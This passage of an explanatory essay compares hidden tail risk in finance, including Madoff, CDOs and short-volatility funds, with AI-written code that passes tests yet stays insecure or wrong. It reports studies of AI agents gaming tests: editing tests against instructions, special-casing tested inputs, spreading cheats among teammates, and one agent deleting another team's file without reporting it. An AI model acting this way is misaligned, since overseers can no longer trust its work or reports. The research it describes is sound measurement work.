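The theory fits AI imperfectly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer study sellers who know what the customer needs and may lie about it. They leave out sellers who differ in ability or put too little effort into the diagnosis, and an AI system's mistakes may have more to do with ability than with fraud. In either case, though, a buyer who can't tell whether work was done carefully has little reason to pay extra for care, and careful suppliers may then struggle to cover the cost of checking.

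### When better checking tools weaken the checkers

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that a company may let its people's skills decline even if it has to pay for all the harm it causes, and that a better automated checker can be the reason.

In one economic model, a company detects errors by adding together basic evidence that anyone could use, the skill of its staff and the output of an automated checker. Extra evidence usually helps less when the company already has a lot. With a weak checker and barely trained staff, one extra unit of skill raises detection from about 53% to 64%. With a strong checker, the same unit raises it from 99.3% to 99.5%. Skill fades without practice, and practice is expensive because people work more slowly than the AI. The company therefore cuts back on practice as the checker improves, even though it knows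 the checker will sometimes fail.

Gan and Gan simulated three companies that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each company's checker works for a long time and then fails:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Unaided detection when it first fails | Unaided detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
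| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers come from a model with chosen settings, not from measurements of any real company. They also show each company at its worst moment, just after a long period in which the checker worked. Averaged over good and bad times, the company with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The best checker also leads to the lowest total cost, so a company that cares only about its average loss is right to buy it and let people's checking skills decline.

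The result holds only if human skill adds something while the checker is working. If people mattered only after it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skills less valuable. Skill and automated evidence must also be substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. In this model they always are if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than 2.28% of sound work; the simulation allows 5%. Under a stricter limit, a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the existing checker and the basic evidence together already find at least half of the errors. Some real tools might instead make expert judgment more valuable. Studies of people who work with AI are needed to determine whether skills fade this way in practice.

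The simulated companies notice as soon as the checker fails and start retraining immediately. A checker that failed silently would be more dangerous. The model also leaves out automation bias.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause still helps. With the intermediate checker, unaided detection at the start of an interruption is 23% if the company bears only 30% of the harm, and 50% if it bears all of it. But anyone who wants good detection at every moment, not just on average, has to require it separately. In the simulation, a rule that unaided detection must never fall below 50% adds nothing to the company's costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Companies would also need to measure unaided detection, and Gan and Gan propose a set of tests for this.

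A cheaper emergency measure is to let reviewers flag more work as suspicious. If the company with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the share of flawed work its reviewers catch unaided at the start of an interruption rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, but people then have to deal with four times as many false alarms.

Retraining people only after the checker fails does not protect the work that arrives before the training takes effect. Suppose new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period. A company that starts with exactly the skill it needs will have only 73% of it by the fourth period. To have enough throughout, it has to start with 37% more than it needs.

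## The record of finance, where good returns have hidden the risk of collapse

A company that skips its checks saves a little money every month until something goes wrong. An investment fund can make money in a similar way, by selling insurance against a rare disaster. Suppose a fund collects premiums worth 1% of its assets every month, and each month there is a 1% chance of an event that wipes it out. Its expected gain is almost zero, because 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999. The manager needs no skill, yet the fund has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of getting through five years without the event. If it does, it will have grown by 82% without a losing month.

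Suppose that half of all funds with steady returns of 1% a month work this way, and the other half have managers who really can earn 1% a month safely. After five years, 55% of the insurance sellers and all of the skilled managers still have perfect records. An investor who picks a fund with a perfect record then has a 35% chance of picking an insurance seller, down from 50% at the start. By the rule of three, a fund with 60 good months could still have a monthly chance of collapse of almost 5%. But an investor who reads the fund's contracts can see what it sells before it collects any premiums.

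### Track records that need no skill

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools, often keep their contracts secret. To show how good a fund's record can look despite the risk of collapse, Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and applied its strategy to real market prices from 1992 to 1999. Each month the fund sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. These options insure the buyer against a falling market by paying out if the index falls by more than about 7% within three months.

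| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Losing months (of 96) | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The Sharpe ratio is a fund's return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of the fund's returns. Investors use it to compare funds that take different amounts of risk. But volatility measures how much returns have moved so far, so investors can learn little from it about a loss that has not happened yet.

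The simulated fund's one bad spell came in August and September 1998, when it lost almost a third of its value after Russia defaulted on its debt. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November, and finished the year up 87%. Many investors would probably have taken the recovery as evidence that the manager could handle a crisis.

Anyone who saw the fund's list of options would understand what it was doing. Lo therefore invented a second fund that never sells an option. It trades 500 stocks, and its weekly trades in one of them look like ordinary bargain hunting because it buys when the price falls and sells when it rises. But the size of the trades and the amount of borrowing reproduce the payoff from selling a put option on ten million shares, a risk that an investor could miss even after seeing every position in the fund.

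Selling this kind of insurance can be legitimate. Lo points out that reinsurance companies do it for hurricanes and earthquakes, but they estimate the odds and hold reserves against the losses. Those odds are nearly impossible to estimate from a track record alone. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, Lo calculates that estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

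*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an even simpler scheme. A manager called Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10% a year. Oz sells 111 options, each of which pays $1 million if the stock market rises by more than a certain amount that year. The chance of this is 10%, so the options sell for $100,000 each. Oz puts the proceeds and the investors' money, about $111 million in total, in government bonds that pay 4%. Nine times out of ten the options expire worthless, and the investors' $100 million has become $115.5 million before fees. If the market does rise enough, the option holders take $111 million and the investors keep about $4.5 million.

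Oz charges a common hedge fund fee, 2% of the assets each year plus 20% of any gains above the bond rate. The expected fees over five years exceed $19 million. There is a 59% chance that the fund closes after five years without a crash, in which case nobody ever finds out that it was at risk of one.

The scheme can copy any record of beating a benchmark. To multiply the fund's money by *x* in a year, relative to the benchmark, the manager sells options that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*, at a fair price of 1 − 1/*x* dollars. A fund that starts with *w* dollars and sells *c* options has *w* + *c*(1 − 1/*x*) dollars, which must cover a payout of *c*, so *c* = *xw*. The options expire worthless with probability 1/*x*, and the fund then keeps all *xw* dollars; otherwise it has nothing. The chance of copying a whole record is one divided by the product of the yearly multiples. The chance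 of beating the benchmark by 10% five years in a row is therefore 1/1.1⁵, or 62%.

While the copied record lasts, an unskilled manager earns the same fees as a skilled one. If the contract has no penalties, the manager loses only future fees in a crash. Foster and Young prove that under any such contract, the unskilled manager's expected fees, as a share of the fund's expected value, are at least as high as those of a skilled manager with the same record. Their later paper, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), shows that unskilled managers can still capture a substantial part of the fees even if investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties for poor performance. Managers can game any way of paying for performance, although there are measures of performance that they can't manipulate.

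### Mortgage securities and AIG, to 2008

Before 2008, banks turned risky mortgages into securities that most investors considered virtually free of risk. They pooled the loans and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches, a product known as a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The junior tranches take the first losses, and the senior tranches lose money only after the junior ones are worthless.

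*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how pooling risky bonds and dividing the pool into tranches can produce safe securities, and how this can fail. Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and they back a senior tranche that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche has a 1% chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10%, and the tranche is no safer than the bonds. The agencies that rated these tranches had built their expertise by rating the bonds of single companies, and for that work they never needed to know whether defaults would coincide.

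Banks also repeated the procedure, making new CDOs from the middle tranches of old ones. Coval and colleagues simulated both kinds of product. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds and assumed that each bond had a 5% chance of default within five years. Then they worked out what rating each tranche would deserve if that assumption was wrong:

| Chance that a bond defaults | Senior tranche of an ordinary CDO | Middle tranche of a CDO made from CDOs | Senior tranche of a CDO made from CDOs |
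|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as assumed) | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |

In the table, which leaves out pluses and minuses, AAA is the top rating and BBB is the lowest investment-grade band. The first round of pooling is fairly robust, since at a 10% default rate the ordinary senior tranche loses only 0.01% of its expected payoff. At the same default rate, the middle tranche of the second round loses half of its expected payoff.

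The raters had little evidence to check their assumptions against. Lending to subprime borrowers, who have weak credit histories, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Most of the loans were therefore new, and few had defaulted, partly because the economy was growing. House prices then fell, and many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth.

Some of the warning signs were public. About 60% of structured products worldwide had a AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. Moody's, one of the main rating agencies, reported that it earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products. Ratings and prices then fell quickly. Of 30 AAA tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to junk status. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by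 August 2008.

Senior tranches lose money only when many borrowers default at once, which mostly happens in a severe downturn. Coval and colleagues therefore describe buyers of these tranches as selling insurance against a collapse of the whole economy, for much too low a premium. The American insurer AIG sold this insurance explicitly, through credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a security defaults) on tens of billions of dollars' worth of top-rated tranches. As the tranches lost value, the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion to keep it from failing.

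Some investors saw the danger and bet against the mortgages. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleged that the bank Goldman Sachs had let one of them, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, help choose particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. Two European banks that didn't know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages lost almost $1 billion on Abacus within months.

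A careful buyer might not have been able to detect this kind of selection. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) models a bank that sells thousands of CDOs and knows which classes of mortgage are worthless. If the bank spreads the mortgages at random, the worthless ones do little harm, since each CDO can absorb a few. But the bank can slip extra worthless mortgages into a small group of CDOs, just enough to make that group much more likely to fail.

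The bank can do this in public view. A diagram of the deals would have a dot for every class of mortgage and every CDO, and a line between them wherever a CDO contains that class. The rigged group is a patch with more lines than chance would produce. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible patch, but many computer scientists believe that no practical method can find the rigged one. Creating the patch is much easier than finding it, just as multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 is much easier than working out which two primes give 39,888,977. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank rigged the pools even after they have lost their money.

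The argument depends on an unproved conjecture and a very simplified market. Arora and colleagues expect the argument to be difficult to test on historical data, and they show that banks in their simple setting could design tamper-proof products. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010), a follow-up paper, says that sellers appear to have packed bad assets into CDOs without the buyers' knowledge. Even so, the modelling errors that Coval and colleagues describe could have caused huge losses without rigging.

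### Madoff

Bernard Madoff sent his clients statements showing steady gains from share and options trades he never made, so the gains hid a fraud rather than risky investments. He ran a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with deposits from new clients. When he confessed in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion, almost none of which existed.

In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the US Senate how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. The SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. The 2005 version of one was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC also obtained internal emails in which employees of another firm worked out, from public information, that Madoff could not be trading options as he claimed. They saw that the exchanges did not handle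 enough options, and they thought it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side of the trades privately.

These employees couldn't see Madoff's trades, but they could see that his stated method would not produce his stated results. Many private firms reached the same conclusion and decided not to invest. They had no legal power to demand records. The SEC did, and it carried out two investigations and three examinations without once verifying the trades through an independent third party:

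- In 1992, examiners wanted the records of the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of share holdings. They got them from Madoff instead of asking the company.
- In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it. One drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data, then never sent it because the data would take too long to review. The other asked a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear trades, learned that there had been no activity in his account, and did not follow up.
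- In the investigation that began in 2006, staff asked the industry body whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. They learned that he held none and took no further steps.

Kotz found no evidence that personal connections had influenced the examiners. The examiners were relatively inexperienced, defined the examinations too narrowly, accepted implausible answers, and did not check the central fact. The examinations then made the fraud more convincing, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business.

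### The volatility funds of February 2018

LJM, a Chicago firm that sold options on S&P 500 futures, ran real funds much like Lo's imaginary one. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), LJM's funds grew from about $450 million in February 2016 to $1.3 billion two years later. LJM told investors that it tested its portfolio against events such as the 2008 failure of the bank Lehman Brothers, and that its most cautious fund could be expected to lose at most about 20% in a day.

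The SEC alleged that LJM's chief risk officer had actually produced the 20% figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounding up. Every trading day, the firm did run tests based on past crises, and these nearly always showed larger possible losses than it disclosed. On many days the possible losses approached or exceeded 100% of the funds' value. LJM's owner wrote "Hell I would run" in an email about how to answer investors who asked about the worst case.

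Over two trading days in February 2018, the funds lost more than $1 billion, about 80% of their value. The SEC (2025) settled the case seven years later. The defendants agreed to pay about $6 million in total, roughly 0.6% of what investors had lost, without admitting or denying the allegations.

Other investors lost money that week on a risk that nobody had concealed. Credit Suisse had issued XIV, a product that gained value when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, stayed low or fell. XIV was worth more than $2 billion in late January, according to InvestmentNews' *ETFs tied to volatility index suffer*. On 5 February it lost 84% of its value, and Credit Suisse terminated it. A similar ProShares fund fell 83%.

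The terms of XIV allowed for termination after a one-day loss of 80%. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, explains in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) that issuers sold such products as short-term hedges, but many investors used them for long-term bets. Every afternoon, the issuers had to adjust their holdings. When volatility rose, issuers of products that bet on low volatility had to buy VIX futures to limit their exposure, and so did issuers of products that made the opposite bet with borrowed money. This buying raised the price, which forced them to buy more. Other traders understood the mechanism well enough to start bidding up prices about 45 minutes before the issuers made their adjustments.

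Something similar happened two years later, in March 2020, when some of an investment adviser's funds lost more than 90%. The adviser had overstated how well its hedges would protect clients in a crash, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022).

### Which remedies worked

In each of these cases, investors had seen good, steady results before the losses came, and by then other people had collected their fees. Rating agencies were paid when a security came to market, and fund managers were paid every year. Understanding a CDO made from other CDOs took a lot of work, but one letter to the right institution would probably have been enough to check Madoff's fund.

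Kotz makes the strongest case for custody checks, in which an independent party confirms that the assets and trades exist. His outside experts considered this the most critical step in examining a possible Ponzi scheme, and he proposed that examiners verify a sample of trades or balances this way whenever they investigate a fraud allegation. But a custody check would not have helped LJM's investors, because LJM held the positions it reported.

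Stress tests would have helped investors. LJM's own tests repeatedly showed the danger, but they protected no one because the people who saw the results were also earning the fees. Coval and colleagues' table is also a stress test, and investors could have made a similar one. Fitch, another rating agency, put a spreadsheet version of its rating model online, so a buyer could have raised the default rate and watched the ratings fall. A stress test needs a scenario worse than anything in the recent record. LJM's figure of 20% shows what can happen when someone extrapolates from a few calm years.

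Disclosing positions has a mixed record. It would have exposed Capital Decimation Partners, but not Lo's second fund, and possibly not a rigged set of CDOs. XIV's investors could read its terms and still lost their money. Disclosure is useful when somebody is able and willing to analyse what it reveals, as the traders who anticipated XIV's buying did.

Deferred pay on its own is the weakest of the four remedies. If investors in the fund that earns 1% a month withheld every fee for ten years, an unskilled manager would still have a 30% chance of collecting them all. Foster and Young conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks won't stop this kind of gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

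### How far the comparison with AI goes

Financial losses eventually show up in the accounts. Madoff's clients asked for their money and he didn't have it. But a hidden defect in AI work may never be discovered. If the booking site's code leaks card numbers, the customers who suffer fraud may never trace it to the site, and the company may keep counting the code as a success. The financial cases therefore show how long hidden risk can last before a collapse, but not how often hidden defects in AI work will be discovered.

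Much AI work also doesn't involve the trade that made these funds dangerous, a steady gain in exchange for a small chance of ruin. Badly written sales reports do limited harm, even if there are many of them. The comparison is closest when a company saves a little money each month by not checking something that could cost it a great deal if it failed, such as the code that protects customers' payment details.

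Foster and Young point out that managers who sincerely believe in their own skill have the same incentives as con artists and can harm investors just as badly. This bears on the more common objection that people caused the financial disasters on purpose. Madoff lied, and the SEC alleged that LJM did, while an AI system doesn't collect a fee and so may seem to have no reason to hide anything. However, the people who sell or use AI work do collect money before its defects appear, as in the case of a company that bears only 10% of the harm.

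Selection can also produce a misleading record without any dishonesty. Lo considers 30 funds whose managers have no skill. On average, the best of them will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2 by luck alone, slightly better than that of Capital Decimation Partners. A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score faces the same problem.

In another of Lo's models, two funds are unrelated in normal times, but in any period there is a one in 1,000 chance of a shock that hits both. With the numbers Lo chooses, the correlation between their returns is about 0.9 during a shock but less than 0.01 overall. An investor who looks at the overall figure would conclude that holding both funds spreads the risk. If many lenders used the same AI model to approve loans, their mistakes could look just as unrelated until a recession exposed them all at once.

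In one respect, AI work is easier to check than a fund. Investors can't cause a market crash to see what happens to their money, so they have to rely on models of one. But before the booking site opens to customers, a programmer can make a copy of it, fill the copy's disk, send it thousands of malformed payments and see what breaks.

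## Tests of AI-written code that passes its checks and is still defective

Deliberately filling the disk of a copied website is an unusually demanding test. Most automated tests are small programs that run a piece of code on inputs somebody chose and compare the results with the answers that person expected. A software team may run hundreds of them after every change. Passing them doesn't show how the code handles other inputs or many users at once, or whether it does anything harmful while returning the right answer.

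### A function that passes its tests

Suppose an AI system writes this function for the booking site, in the programming language Python, to cancel a booking and refund the customer:

```python
def cancel(booking_id, user):
    booking = bookings[booking_id]
    if booking.status == "cancelled":
        return "Already cancelled"
    refund(booking.card, booking.price)
    booking.status = "cancelled"
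    return "Cancelled"
```

The function passes both of the owner's tests. In the first, Ana cancels her booking and gets her money back. In the second, she tries to cancel the same booking again and gets no second refund.

The function is unsafe because it never uses `user`, the name of the person who sent the request, so Ben can cancel Ana's booking just by sending its number. Tests often fail to catch a missing permission check because programmers mostly test what users should be able to do, and a function that lets everyone do everything passes those tests. A third test, checking that Ben can't cancel Ana's booking, would catch the fault, but somebody has to think of writing it.

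The function also has a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. If Ana clicks twice and her two requests arrive at almost the same moment, both can pass the status check before either changes the status, and she gets two refunds. The second test misses this because it waits for the first cancellation to finish before starting the second. Even a test that sends both requests together might pass 999 times in 1,000.

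Code that passes its tests can also fail on rare inputs. A customer who paid half the price with a gift voucher gets the full price refunded to their card, and neither test includes a voucher.

Other code works today but is hard to change. If the AI has copied the refund rule into three parts of the site, the owner has to find all three whenever the refund policy changes. Tests check what the code does, so they pass however badly it is organised. A competent programmer reading the function would probably notice the unused name within a minute.

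### What human reviewers find

Researchers can look for such faults by giving code that has passed its tests to a stricter judge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers, the programmers who look after the code, an average of 1.3 hours each. One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. The human author had written 26 tests for it. In one, the function receives emojis of a flower, a pizza and a pointing hand, and has to return only the pizza.

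The agent couldn't see the tests, so it could not tailor its code to them. Its code passed all of the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none were ready to go into the project without changes. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task.

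Any reviewer would see most of the defects in those four submissions at once. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Only one failed to do its main job correctly. One failure in four is worrying, but four submissions are far too few to estimate a rate.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with more code and better judges. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes tests based on the original human fix. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 solutions by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Most of the solutions had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

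The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. To allow for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores.

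The maintainers rejected some solutions for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, and others for being badly written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved many more problems than the model before it, but also produced more solutions that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

Each model had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after a reviewer comments, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. It thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality.

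Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in these projects to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

A more serious problem is that models may have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a newer benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions have entered training data. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass the tests without being able to solve a similar problem in a company's private code.

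### Working code that is insecure

Adding a second, hidden set of tests is faster than asking maintainers to read everything, and it works best when researchers know which fault to look for. Security researchers often know this because projects publish their fixes.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features in open-source Python projects that a programmer had first written insecurely and somebody had later fixed. (Vibe coding means describing software to an AI system and using the code it writes with little review.) They deleted each feature and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description that covered what it should do but not how to make it secure. Each feature had, on average, 67 tests of whether it worked and 3.5 tests of whether it was secure.

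The agent that most often wrote working code, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, did so for 57% of the tasks. Its code both worked and passed the security tests for only 11.8% of the tasks. Anyone who accepted its code because it worked would therefore have accepted a known kind of security flaw about four times out of five.

BaxBench, an earlier benchmark, also scores function and security separately, using expert-designed attacks on web applications. According to Zhao and colleagues, it covers 13 kinds of weakness. SusVibes covers 79, and the agents it tests must work inside existing projects averaging 236,000 lines of code.

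One of the failures was in a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version replied immediately. Its replies were all correct, so it would pass a test that only compares answers, but an attacker who timed them could work out which usernames existed and then target those people.

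Warning the agent about security weaknesses helped little. When Zhao and colleagues told it which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they asked it to pick the relevant weaknesses from a list before it started, that share was 14.5%, but the share with working code, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. Some solutions that had been secure and correct stopped working, perhaps because the agent neglected other requirements while focusing on security.

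### Code that passes because the agent cheated

The agents in SusVibes at least built what the user had asked for. An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it. This is called reward hacking, and it is hard to count because test results alone don't reveal it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this problem by altering the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the agents to put the instructions first and not to change the tests, so any agent that passed a task had cheated.

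GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles with one wrong expected answer. Some agents changed the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

How often the agents cheated depended heavily on how Zhong and colleagues set up the work:

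- **Instructions.** On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when the instructions told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions only reduced its cheating from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When GPT-5 could stop and ask for human help, its cheating on those larger tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
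- **Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

These rates come from tasks that agents had no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on tasks they could do properly.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If the same happens in companies, cheating will cluster in certain projects, and an auditor who samples only a few could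 easily miss it.

Extra tests may not be enough to detect cheating afterwards. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy, compared several detection methods and found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but not any others.

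In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the range as 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

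Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The task would have looked successful to anyone who checked only whether the agent had met the storage target.

The small differences between the best models mean little because the uncertainty is large. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps the scenarios private so they stay out of training data, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

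A low rate on one set of tasks is also weak evidence of a low rate on another. GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on one set and 76% on another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark.

People also report cheating in everyday use. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't show how common cheating is because there is no count of the jobs that went well.

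### Whether newer models have closed the gap

It is unclear whether tests are becoming more misleading about which AI-written code maintainers will accept. In METR's study, automated scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, which would mean that they are. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if METR counts only models that were the best available when they came out.

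The security results are clearer. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes on new models. The table shows results for four Claude models, all using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The first three results are from February and March 2026. The newest is the Endor Labs result for Claude Fable 5.1, which was released that September.

| Model | Tasks with working code | Tasks with working, secure code | Tasks with working, insecure code | Share of working code that is insecure |
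|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60.3% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 57% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the models became much better at writing code that works but hardly any better at making it secure. A user who accepted whatever worked would have ended up with insecure code on 39% of the tasks with Sonnet 4 and 68% with Opus 4.6. A better model can therefore do more damage, because less of its bad work fails visibly. Fable 5.1 wrote more than three times as much secure code as Opus 4.6, but most of its working code still failed the security tests.

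OpenAI's models improved more slowly over the generations that Endor Labs tested with the coding tool Codex. GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 63.1% of the tasks and secure code for 21.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 70.9% and secure code for 23.5%. About two-thirds of each model's working code was insecure.

These comparisons are rough, partly because the security scores were flawed. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, found that some agents had scored well by recalling the published fix from training or finding traces of it in the project's files. Endor Labs rescored the affected results, and the large gap between working and secure code remained.

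Cheating seems to have become less common in some model families. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. I expect developers to keep reducing the kinds of cheating that researchers can measure, but these may not include all the kinds that matter.

### The comparison with human programmers

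Human programmers also write code that passes its tests and then fails. Every task in SusVibes comes from a security flaw that a person wrote and a project accepted. Because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that people had failed at, the original human versions would score 100% on function and 0% on security. Fable 5.1 scored higher on security, at 37.4%, but this doesn't show that it writes more secure code than people do in general. If they had chosen 186 features that an AI system had written insecurely, that system would have scored 0% on security and human programmers would have looked much better.

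METR's 2026 study has a more useful baseline, because the same maintainers judged human and AI solutions to the same problems without knowing which was which. They accepted 68% of the human solutions and about half that share of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. This comparison favours the human programmers, because their solutions had already been reviewed and revised, while the models' solutions were first attempts. Neither study shows that an AI system makes more hidden mistakes than a person would under the same conditions.

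Passing tests was never enough to show that code is sound, as the objection says. But even if AI code is no worse than human code, more hidden defects will reach customers when code is produced faster than people can review it, as in the example of 800 changes a week. Training a model to pass tests can also mean that the faults left in its code are mostly ones that tests miss.

### What benchmarks leave out

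On SusVibes, 57% of Fable 5.1's working code was insecure, but that rate can't be applied to all the working code a company gets from the model. Every SusVibes task involves a feature where someone has already made a security mistake, while much ordinary code, such as the layout of a page, gives an attacker little to exploit. A company that wants to know its own rate has to test a sample of its own code.

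The security scores may also be too high, because the tests for each task check only for the flaw found in the original feature. If an agent avoids that flaw but introduces another, the benchmark still counts its code as secure.

Benchmarks usually test one change at a time, on a copy of the project that nobody else is using. In METR's 2026 sample, the human solutions changed only about 17 lines of code on average. A large live system may receive thousands of changes a year, some of which are dangerous only in combination. For example, one change might let hotel staff see all bookings, and a later one might give temporary accounts the same access as staff. Each could pass its own tests, but together they would let temporary accounts see all bookings. Benchmarks also finish too soon to reveal slow failures, such as a log file that fills the disk after seven months, and they rarely have enough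 simultaneous users to expose a race condition.

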